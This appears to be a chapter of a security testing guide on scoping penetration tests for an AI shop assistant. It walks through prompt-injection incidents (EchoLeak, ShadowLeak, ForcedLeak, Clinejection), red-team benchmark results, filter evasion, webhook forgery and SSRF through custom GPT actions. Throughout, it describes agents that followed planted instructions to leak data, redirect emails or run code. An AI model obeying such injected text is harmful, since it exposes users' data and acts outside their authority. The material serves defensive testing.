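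Microsoft says that the flaw affected no customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also records no exploitation, but it dates from 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it as 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and includes minor changes to data, but the database's rating is based on neither assumption. According to The Next Web, researchers have since found other flaws in Copilot that leak data after one click, including Reprompt and SearchLeak.

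*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in which researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and open an attacker's web address with that data attached. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring, so testers need to choose carefully where they look for leaks. They can set up their own server to see whether it receives any data.

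### What the scope should name

A scope that says only "file upload and email" doesn't tell the testers what to test. The shop's scope could contain the entries below. Each test has a pass criterion that the testers can check without judging how sensible the assistant's reply sounds.

| Scope entry | Test | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| File types | Send a forbidden type under a permitted file name, directly to the endpoint | The server rejects it before any parser opens it |
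| Size limits, including pages and image dimensions | Send files just below and just above each limit | The server rejects the files above the limit, and the model receives the visible content of the others without additions |
| Parsers, with their versions | Upload a file that refers to the testers' server | No parser contacts that server or any internal address |
| Image resizing | Upload a picture whose instructions appear only after shrinking | No tool call follows from those instructions |
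| Attachments | Email a PDF with a hidden request for a refund | No refund, changed record or unrequested email results |
| Forwarded and quoted mail | Have a test employee forward a stranger's email | The stranger's text gains none of the employee's permissions |
| Shared mailboxes | Send one injected email, then ask ordinary questions from several staff accounts | No account sees data it may not open, and the testers' server receives nothing |
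| Automatic triggers | Send an injected email while no staff are on duty | The agent takes no sensitive action until a person approves it |

Forwarded mail needs its own entry because the sender changes. If the shop's assistant trusts messages from employees, it may also trust a stranger's text when an employee forwards it with the question "Can you deal with this?" In a shared mailbox, the assistant can retrieve the same injected email when answering several people's questions, and one of them may have access to far more than the others.

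The testers should also be able to see the extracted text and the resized image, to help them work out why an attack failed. If they email a hidden refund request and no refund follows, the parser may have dropped the text, a filter may have blocked it, the model may have ignored it, or the payment code may have refused the call. Only in the last case can the shop be confident that a better-worded email would also fail to get a refund.

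The scope should also set how many times to try each attack. If even one attempt obtains a refund, the system has failed the test. An attack that works one time in ten has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, if the attempts are independent, so 20 failures are fairly good evidence against a frequent problem but poor evidence against a rare one.

### Whether a filter is enough

The shop's manager might object that a good filter in front of the model would make most of these tests unnecessary. Current detectors do help. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection, and most of the injections came from real websites. A small detector trained on these pairs reached an F1 score of 98.29 out of 100 on the pages' original HTML. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector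 finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML and up to 7.40% of the same pages in other text formats. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models by F1, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15%. If the rates were the same for email, 1,000 honest messages would cause between 14 and 74 false alarms with the small detector and roughly 140 to 150 with Astra. The shop might get more, since customers routinely send a support mailbox instructions such as "Please refund me."

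A separate detector can still be useful, because a model may recognise an injection when asked about it but still follow it while doing a task. Chen and colleagues found that, of the injections a model followed, the same model had flagged 74% in a separate detection test.

However, attackers can revise their text. In the same study, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven AI agents. After up to 64 attempts with automated revisions, the attack success rate ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Kimi K2. When the attacker wanted to change something in the application, such as by issuing a refund, the rate for Sonnet 5 was about 8%.

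Filters have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks beat all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. In the other, they beat all twelve, with rates above 90%. The paper attributes this to attackers who know a model's internal parameters or can find a detector's decision boundary. Someone who emails the shop won't have the parameters but may be able to infer the boundary from the replies.

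Some detectors mainly recognise text that looks like an attack. In a small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), two widely available classifiers flagged all three obvious jailbreaks but none of the 19 sets of test material. *MUZZLE* (2026) reports weak detection of injections that an automated red team found against web agents. Several detectors did better when given the malicious text without the surrounding page, but still caught at most 60%. EchoLeak's email evaded detection for a similar reason.

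The best result for filters came from checking the model's output rather than its input. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest held for about 250 rounds. These were direct attacks that tried to extract information. Searching an answer for a known secret is easier for a program than deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. Copilot's removal of external links was also an output filter, and it failed because it didn't cover one link notation.

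Even a filter that stops 95% of injected instructions has a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 malicious emails, assuming each attempt is independent. Such a filter also won't stop a malicious playlist from exploiting a parser, or catch a receipt with a false amount, since the receipt contains no injected instruction.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model may produce any output once it has received untrusted input. The shop's testers can follow this advice by running each test twice, once with the filter on and once with it off in a test copy of the system. If the refund goes through only with the filter off, then only the filter prevents the refund, and the shop still needs a limit in its payment code.

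## Connected services and the responses their tools return

A cautious developer may filter emails and uploads but trust data from the shop's own database. Customers can write to their own records, so a tool response can contain a prompt injection even when the tool and the database work as intended.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to add this quarter's orders to a business customer's record and email a summary to the customer's contact. The tool loop then runs like this:

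1. The model outputs a call to the customer database, and the shop's server fetches the record.
2. The record comes back as the tool response. One of its notes, which an outsider typed into a form weeks ago, states that summaries for this account now go to a new address.
3. The server adds the record to the model's context and runs the model again. The model outputs a call that updates the record, as the employee asked.
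4. The model outputs a call to the email tool, with the summary as the text and the address from the note as the recipient.
5. The mail service receives the call with the shop's own credentials and sends the message. The assistant reports that it has finished.

The attacker wrote to the database, the assistant read from it, and the harm came when the assistant wrote to the mail service. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, call this the read-write gap and illustrate it with almost the same case, in which a note in a Salesforce account diverts a progress summary. A reviewer who checked each service separately would find nothing wrong, since the assistant needs to read records and send email.

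The gap can also exist within a single service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an email with instructions in white text for an assistant to forward every message containing the word "confidential" before drafting the replies its user wanted.

The employee approved an email to the customer's contact but gave no address, and the note in the customer record supplies one. Dingeto and Leeney call this underspecified authorization, where the user approves an action but leaves a detail open and the attacker fills it in. The note doesn't have to look like an attack, and a detector that scans for commands to ignore earlier instructions would find none in it.

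### A public form that fed a sales agent

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and leads (potential customers). Its Web-to-Lead function saves each submission from a form on a company's public website as a lead, which employees can then ask about through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Noma found a way to steal customer data through this arrangement and told Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The flaw, called ForcedLeak, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

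Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's Description field. The field accepts about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), so the instructions can be very detailed. According to Information Security Buzz, the attack took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then followed the planted instructions and sent customer data out in an image request, the same kind of exfiltration that EchoLeak used.

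Salesforce allowed such requests only to domains on an allowlist. One of those domains had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. Salesforce secured the domain again and, by 8 September, was enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Salesforce Ben quotes a company spokesperson describing patches that prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

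These measures block the route Noma used to get data out. A stranger's text can still reach the agent, so an attacker could try for a different result, such as changing a record.

A tester needs the public form to plant the text as a stranger would, and the Agentforce chat to see what happens after the form accepts the submission. The test also needs an employee account for asking ordinary questions about new leads, and someone to check who owns each domain on the list. The agent's tool list would not have revealed that data could leave through an image request, because an image request needs no tool.

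### How often such attacks work in AgentRedBench

Dingeto and Leeney built mock versions of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with the same tool definitions as the real ones. They then wrote 215 scenarios, each with an ordinary user request, a place where an outsider could have written text, and a sign that the attack succeeded that a judge can check, such as an email to the attacker's address.

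Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the injected text for each run. One of eight target models carried out the user's task, and Haiku then judged the record of the run. After a failure, the attacker model received the judge's explanation and tried again, for up to five attempts in total. A real attacker would rarely get such good feedback.

The attacks tried to place a link in the assistant's answer, change the recipient of a message or change its content. At the shop, changing the content could mean that the right customer receives a confirmation containing the attacker's payment link.

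Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 32.1%. The three GPT-5.4 models ranged from 63.7% to 72.6%, Haiku was at 79.5%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 78.6% to 81.4%, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest. The smallest GPT-5.4 model had the lowest rate of the three, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Dingeto and Leeney attribute them mainly to safety training, which is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

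About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt. In a smaller comparison of 96 scenarios against Haiku, a single attempt succeeded in 55.2%. Sending the same text up to three times raised this to 68.8%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77.1%. The gain from repeating the text is clearer than the additional gain from rewriting it, which is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero.

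Changing the recipient was the hardest attack in this comparison. It succeeded in 22.7% of scenarios on a single attempt, compared with 80.0% for placing a link in the answer. If the shop's testers try only to redirect the summary to another recipient, they will probably underestimate the risk.

A separate set of 50 scenarios covers chains, in which the agent reads the injected text in one service and the attacker wants a change in another. Haiku was the only target, and the attacker had three attempts. The attacker succeeded in 34 scenarios (68.0%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). However, one of the paper's appendices counts 49 such scenarios and postpones the experiments to a later version. The result shows that chains work against Haiku, but not whether they work better or worse than simpler attacks, because the scenarios and the number of attempts differ.

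### What happened when users set limits

Two further types of attack succeeded in only 0 to 2% of cases. In both, the user had set an explicit limit. In one, the user asked the agent to update a ticket's description and no other field, and the injected instruction was to lower the priority as well. In the other, the user asked for a summary of tickets without any comments or changes, and the injected instruction was to add a comment.

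The number of runs behind these low rates is unclear, because the paper's counts for the other three types already add up to 215. A limit also restricts only the actions it lists. In one calendar scenario, the user forbids the agent to modify events or send email, but the attack needs neither because it places a link in the agent's answer.

Customers who ask where their order is won't list forbidden actions in their message. The shop could put these limits in the system prompt, but Dingeto and Leeney tested limits in the user's own request, so their result may not apply there.

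### How far to trust the numbers

Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had worked at least partly. They also count partial successes in the final rates. Both choices push the rates up, so they describe the rates as upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank. But the selection also affects the ranking, because Haiku was tested on scenarios chosen for having worked against it. Its 47-point gap to Sonnet 4.6 is therefore probably too large.

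Sonnet's figure is slightly off in the other direction, because the paper counts 14 scenarios as failed attacks even though the attacker model never produced a usable attack in them. Without those scenarios, Sonnet's rate would be about 34%.

Haiku acted as both attacker and judge, which probably isn't a serious problem. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku in 92.1% of cases on whether any harm had occurred. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 usually found harm that Haiku had missed.

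The authors work for StackOne, an integration company, and the paper also presents their own filter for tool responses. On three models, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 86–88% to about 11%, and it raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses. In a separate test, four existing open-source detectors caught at most 9.8% of the attacks. However, the authors measured the reduction by replaying attacks that had already worked without the filter, so the attacker could not adapt to it. Adaptive attackers have beaten many other filters.

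### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions in which people attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, which would include an unauthorised refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

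The participants chose their own targets and methods, so the difference may partly reflect which scenarios allowed indirect attacks. The models are also old now. Even so, testers who only typed into the chat would have used the less effective method.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, which allowed only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, showed no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with business tools such as email or a shop system (4.82%) than against agents that operate a screen (3.13%) or write code (2.51%).

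The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants found at least one successful attack on every model, and that evaluations have to keep changing because attackers do.

### What developers report for each surface

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model and its testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports injection results separately for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly misjudge the model. In coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards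 lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that it resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the best model in AgentRedBench. Anthropic reports no successful attack on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attack success rates were declining over time.

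OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). At those rates, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeds, compared with nearly three indirect attacks in 100.

A good result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's. Gray Swan's newer public tracker puts Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Companies can run Nemotron on their own servers, which might appeal to a shop that wants to keep customer data in house.

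### Why the rates differ

These tests count different things:

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dingeto and Leeney | Scenarios in which an attack at least partly worked within five attempts | 32.1% to 81.4%, by model |
| Zou and colleagues, indirect attacks | Sessions in which the agent broke a policy | 27.1% on average |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Single attempts that worked | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
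| Dziemian and colleagues, replay | Attacks from the competition that worked again afterwards | 2.5% to 53%, by model |
| Gray Swan's benchmark in the Opus 5 card | Attacks that worked within 15 attempts | 2.0% for Opus 5 |

The most important distinction is between success per attempt and success per scenario. In the 2026 competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The shop should care more about the scenario rate, because an attacker needs to succeed only once to get a refund.

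The number of attempts also matters, though less than it would if attempts were independent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Independent attempts would give about 38% within 15. Some scenarios are evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one mostly fail.

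Test results also depend on which model the attacks first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. The set they published consists of 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. If the shop uses a closed model and tests it only with that set, the result will look good but will be almost no evidence that the model is secure.

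Attackers in the 2026 competition could see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. A stranger filling in a form could not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound. But the attackers also had to hide the attack, which lowers the rate. AgentRedBench mostly did not require hiding, and its users left out details that a plausible note could supply, whereas the harmful action in the competition was always clearly against the user's interests.

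Old attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, which is why it trained a model to find new attacks. PromptArmor, a security vendor, makes a similar case for *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks. The company calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is too strong, since Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for the same model.

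None of these tests used the shop's tools, permissions or system prompt, so their figures can't predict how often an attack on the shop would work. The figures can help the shop choose a model and give its testers a rough idea of how many attempts to plan.

### Permissions and chains in the scope

A scope entry such as "customer database integration" leaves open what the assistant can do there. The shop could begin with a table of who can write and what the assistant can read and change:

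| Service | Outsiders who can write there | What the assistant reads | What the assistant can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Anyone with the address | Messages and attachments | Sends replies and new emails |
| Customer database | Customers, through names and delivery notes | Whole records | Edits records |
| Payment service | Customers, through the payment reference | Details that the refund tool returns | Issues refunds |

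The refund tool in the last row returns a response as well as writing data. If that response includes the payment reference, the model reads whatever the customer typed in that field. This is easy to overlook because the tool seems only to write.

Text from any of the three services might influence a change in any of them. That makes nine combinations, six of which cross from one service to another. A scope that covers one integration at a time rules out those six, so the shop should allow testers to plant text in one service and look for the effect in all the others. For the payment service, testers can enter the text as the reference on their own test payment, which is ordinary use and doesn't attack the payment company's servers.

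Each permission in the last column needs a reason. If the assistant only answers customers who have written to the shop, it doesn't need permission to email arbitrary addresses. Dingeto and Leeney recommend tying the recipient of a reply to the sender of the original message, so that the model never picks an address out of the text. For the quarterly summary, the shop's server could take the address from a field that only staff can edit. Testers can check this by sending the server a crafted tool call with a different address, and the system passes if the server rejects it. The result will still hold when the shop changes its model.

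### Shared service accounts

If the assistant uses one service account for all users, the database can't apply different access rights to customers and managers. An injected note in one customer's record could then lead the assistant to read another customer's record.

The scope should name each service account and include test users who have different rights. The testers plant text in one customer's record, ask about that record as the customer and then as an employee, and check whether either user can see or change anything their rights don't allow. The testers also need logs that show which user the assistant made each call for. Without these logs, the shop would see only that its own account had done something unusual.

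The accounts in a test copy need the same permissions as in production. Developers often use an administrator's account for convenience, but testers then report problems that customers could never cause. If developers use a read-only account for safety, testers miss every attack that ends in writing data.

### MCP servers and newly added tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's tools to an agent in this standard format, so a developer can connect a whole service in one step. This may add far more tools than the developer wanted. In Dingeto and Leeney's setup, the Salesforce connection included 740 tools, and the connection to Intercom, a customer-support platform, included 332. OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 tools in a request, so they had to select a subset for each scenario.

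The shop's assistant may need only two tools from its customer database. The scope should list the tools that are switched on, and the testers should report any tool the assistant doesn't need as a finding. The scope should also state who runs the MCP server, because the server supplies the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Dingeto and Leeney cite a documented incident, disclosed by Trail of Bits, that shows how MCP servers can attack before anyone uses them. If another company runs the server, it can change a description after the test. The testers can at least save the tool list and descriptions on the first day and check them for changes on the last.

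A test soon becomes incomplete when developers add tools. The shop's inventory had six sources and four outcomes, or 24 pairs. Letting the assistant post messages in the staff chat adds an outcome and six pairs. If the assistant also reads the staff chat, there are seven sources and five outcomes, or 35 pairs, 11 of them untested. The scope can list the changes that call for a new test, such as a new tool, a wider permission or a different model. If only a tool has changed, the retest can concentrate on the new pairs, but a new model affects every pair.

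### Attacks that wait

Dingeto and Leeney say delayed activation is one reason chains are harder to defend against. A planted delivery note does nothing until somebody asks about the order, so testers with a two-week contract should plant their texts on the first day and have test users ask everyday questions throughout. If a tool delivers its result later through a webhook, testers also have to check who sent the result.

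The testers should keep a list of every text they plant and remove each one before the engagement ends. Otherwise an employee who opens an old record months later could set off the test attack, and by then nobody may remember where it came from.

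## Webhooks and callback URLs

A tool that takes minutes to answer has to send its result to an address at the shop, and anyone on the internet who learns that address can send requests there too. No customer or employee is logged in when a request arrives, so the server must identify the sender. There is also a risk when the shop's server sends data to an address that an outsider supplied.

Suppose the shop adds two features to its assistant. One has an outside service examine photos of broken goods, which takes several minutes. The other sends delivery updates to business customers' own systems.

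### Three flows, request by request

When a customer pays, the payment company reports the event:

1. The payment company sends a request to the shop's webhook address with an event ID, the order number, the amount and the customer's payment reference.
2. The shop's server checks that the request came from the payment company.
3. The server marks the order as paid and answers with a success code.

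The photo service returns its result separately from the original call:

1. The model outputs a tool call, and the shop's server sends the photo to the service with a job number and a callback URL.
2. The service confirms that it has accepted the job and closes the connection.
3. Minutes later, the service sends its result to the callback URL.
4. The shop's server finds the conversation that belongs to the job, adds the result to the model's context and runs the model again.

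With delivery updates, the shop is the sender:

1. A business customer gives the assistant a URL and asks for updates there.
2. The model outputs a call to a notification tool with that URL.
3. The shop's server sends the order data to the URL.
4. The receiving server answers, perhaps with a redirect, a response that names another address. The shop's server may then send a request there as well.

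An attacker can pose as the payment company or the photo service, and can choose where the delivery updates go. If the scope lists only "webhooks", the testers won't know which of these attacks they may try.

### How a signature identifies the sender

Many services sign their webhooks. The payment company and the shop share a secret, and for each event the payment company computes a code:

HMAC(secret, timestamp + "." + body)

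HMAC is a function that combines a secret key with a message and returns a short code. The payment company computes the code from the request's body (its content) and a timestamp (the time of sending), then puts the timestamp and the code in the request's headers. The shop repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and accepts the request only if the two codes match. Someone without the secret can't compute a valid code, and any change to the body makes the old code invalid.

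The HMAC signature has to cover the timestamp, or someone who captured a genuine request could change its time and send it again. The documentation for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to hand tasks to one another, recommends signing the timestamp and rejecting notifications more than a few minutes old. It also allows simpler methods, such as an API key in a header. An HMAC secret never leaves the two servers, but an API key is sent with every request, so a single leaked log entry may be enough to forge events.

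The shop's developers can get the check wrong in several ways. If they compute the signature from a parsed and reassembled body, a missing space can make genuine events fail, and someone may then switch the check off to get payments working. The server may also skip the check when a request has no signature. A comparison that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when more of the initial characters are right, which can help an attacker guess the value. In *A2A v1.0* (2026), Ghumare therefore advises developers to compare notification tokens in constant time, and the same applies to signatures.

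### Tests for incoming requests

The testers can send the following requests to the payment webhook and the photo service's callback URL:

| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Leave out the signature, or make one with the wrong secret | Reject with status 401 (unauthorized) |
| Keep a genuine signature but raise the amount from 5 to 500 euros | Reject with status 401 |
| Resend a genuine request an hour later | Reject because the timestamp is too old |
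| Resend it with a new timestamp and the old signature | Reject with status 401 |
| Deliver a genuine event twice within a minute | Answer both with success, but apply the event once |
| Send the result of one customer's job to another customer's job | Reject, and leave both jobs unchanged |

The testers have to check the order as well as the status code, because the server may update the order before it checks the signature and still return the correct code. They also need genuine events for comparison, since a server that rejects everything would pass most of these tests. The payment company's test mode can supply these events, or the shop can give the testers the signing secret for a test copy of the system.

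Duplicate events can arrive without an attacker. According to Ghumare, A2A requires agents to attempt delivery at least once and allows duplicates. If the shop's server answered the second copy with an error, the sender might keep trying, so the server should recognise the event ID, report success and do nothing more. Without this check, the shop would lose money if a duplicate credited a customer's account a second time, though marking an order as paid again would be harmless.

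The ID check also catches replays that the timestamp check misses. If the shop accepts requests up to five minutes old, someone can replay a captured request within that time. A genuine retry may arrive hours later with a fresh timestamp and signature but the same event ID, so the shop should remember IDs for as long as the payment company keeps retrying. Testers should also send two copies at the same moment, because a server that looks up the ID before recording it may accept both.

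### A result for somebody else's job

The formula above covers the body but not the URL. Suppose each photo job has its own callback URL ending in the job number, and the body contains only "damage confirmed". Someone who captures that request can resend it within minutes to another job's URL, and the signature will still be valid. The shop would then refund an undamaged cup.

Putting the job number in the signed body closes this gap if the server compares it with the job in the URL. A2A's documentation describes another protection. The party that registers a callback URL also supplies a secret value for the task and checks that each notification contains it. Ghumare recommends a different value for each registration. In an example from a2akit, a toolkit for A2A, the receiver returns status 401 when the value is wrong.

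The shop can also treat the notification only as a sign that the result is ready, then fetch the result itself. A2A's documentation describes this as the typical procedure. A forged notification then causes an unnecessary request but cannot insert a false result. The fetched result can still contain a prompt injection, as tool responses often did in AgentRedBench.

Customers can cause the same mix-up without sending a callback. If the assistant accepts a job number in the chat, a customer can try someone else's. *Security Best Practices* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers this under "state handle hijacking", where a state handle is an identifier that a server gives out so it can find the same piece of work later. Under that guidance, servers should not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should generate random handles and store each with the user's ID, taken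 from the verified login. This matters more as slow tools become common. According to PPC Land, MCP's Tasks extension lets a server answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result.

Testers can start a job from one test account and use the other to request its result. The assistant should respond as it would if the job didn't exist. Ghumare warns that a different response would let an attacker find out which job numbers are real.

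### Attackers' text in a genuine event

A valid signature on a payment webhook shows that the payment company sent the event, but not who wrote the text in it. If a customer types an instruction into the payment reference, the payment company signs that instruction along with the amount.

An incident at Cline, an open-source coding tool with several million installs, shows how much damage text in a genuine event can do. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent in the tool's GitHub repository and allowed it to run commands. Whenever someone opened an issue (a bug report or request that anyone with an account can post), GitHub's automation system started the agent, and the workflow copied the issue's title into its prompt. This didn't involve a webhook, but an attacker didn't need to forge an event because opening an issue created a real one.

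*Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes testing this on a copy of the project. A title that told the agent to install a package led it to run the package's code in every attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate per attempt of any model in Gray Swan's second competition. A good average across many scenarios is evidently a poor guide to the risk in one workflow that passes strangers' text to an agent with command-line access.

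The agent had no permission to publish Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that released a test version every night. The attacker's code could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk so that GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then replace them with manipulated files. The nightly release would load those files and expose its publishing credentials, which also worked for the regular version of Cline.

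The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no useful reply and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day. It also tried to revoke the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, an unknown person used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated program. Cline withdrew the version about eight hours later and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, described OpenClaw as non-malicious.

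Nobody has shown publicly that this person got the token through an issue title. The researcher only presumes it, and the database entry is qualified with "reportedly". Unusual failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February suggest that someone had manipulated the cache, but they don't show how. The researcher's tests are firmer evidence that the title could start the attack.

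The researcher recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. The shop can restrict its payment events further, because the assistant needs only the order number, amount and status. If the accountants want the payment reference, the server can store it where the assistant's order lookup doesn't return it. Testers can pay for a test order with a distinctive phrase in the payment reference, ask the assistant about the order and search the model's context for the phrase.

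### The n8n form flaw

Some addresses can't require a signature because the public has to use them. n8n, a platform for automating work between services, offers web forms that start a workflow when someone submits them. In *Ni8mare* (2026), Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, describes how an attacker could use such a form to take control of the whole server. The flaw, CVE-2026-21858, has a severity score of 10 out of 10.

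n8n chose a parser for each request body based on its declared content type. For a file upload, the parser saved the file in a temporary folder under a random name and recorded its location in memory. For other types, a general parser copied the submitted data into the same area of memory. The form's code then read the file's location without checking which parser had run. An attacker could therefore declare another type and supply the path of any file on the server, which n8n would treat as the upload.

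Attias demonstrated the attack on a company knowledge base in which employees add documents through a form and ask about them in a chat. Attias submitted the location of n8n's database, then asked the chat for the administrator's details. Doing the same with a configuration file revealed the key n8n uses to sign login cookies. With this key and the administrator's details, Attias could forge an administrator's login and create a workflow that ran commands on the server.

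The attacker needed the form to load the files and the chat to read them, so testers who used only one of the two could have missed the flaw. The chat would have given them no reason to suspect the form, and the form might have shown only a successful upload. n8n servers often store passwords and keys for many other services, so the damage could spread well beyond the knowledge base.

The flaw affected n8n versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026). n8n released the fix on 18 November 2025, nine days after Cyera's report, but did not publish its advisory until 7 January 2026, so customers had little reason to hurry with the update during those seven weeks. Cyera estimates that the flaw affected 100,000 servers worldwide. Fewer were probably open to the attack, which required a form that accepted files without checking the content type,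 according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026).

If someone on the shop's support team uses n8n to forward attachments, the n8n forms belong in the scope. Testers can upload a file with a false content type to a form, and the server should reject it before any workflow starts. Attias also advises companies to require a login for every form. The shop could do that for returns but not for questions from people who haven't bought anything yet.

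### When an outsider chooses the address

The notification tool sends a request to whatever URL the customer supplies. An attacker could supply an internal address, which would be server-side request forgery, as with the playlist that exploited FFmpeg. The attacker needs no malformed file here because the tool is designed to send requests.

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found such a flaw in ChatGPT while building a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT for a particular purpose), according to SecurityWeek. Builders can define "actions", which connect a custom GPT to outside services through URLs. OpenAI's servers did not check these URLs properly.

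Krut targeted Azure's metadata service, which gives a cloud machine its settings and temporary credentials at the internal address 169.254.169.254. According to BeyondMachines, Krut entered an external HTTPS address that redirected to the internal one, and ChatGPT's server followed the redirect. Azure requires a special header on such requests to prevent this kind of attack, but Krut added the header through the settings for a custom API key. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, rates the flaw as high severity, says it could have exposed Azure credentials and reports that OpenAI has fixed it.

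A check of the first URL would have passed, since that address was public. The header would have stopped an attacker who controlled only the URL, but the feature gave Krut control of both. Testers should therefore try every field that ends up in the outgoing request, including header names.

LibreChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, had a similar flaw in version 0.8.1-rc2. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, the default settings did not restrict which services an agent's actions could contact, so agents could also reach internal components.

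### Address checks and network limits

To prevent requests to internal addresses, the Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends blocking private, loopback and link-local address ranges, the last of which includes cloud metadata services. It advises developers against writing this check themselves because attackers can write the same address in several notations, and homemade checks often miss some.

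A domain name makes the check harder. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain resolves to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects moments later. In *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, Syed (2026) warns that both rebinding and redirects can defeat a simple block on the metadata address. The server should connect to the address it checked, and either refuse redirects or check each new address the same way.

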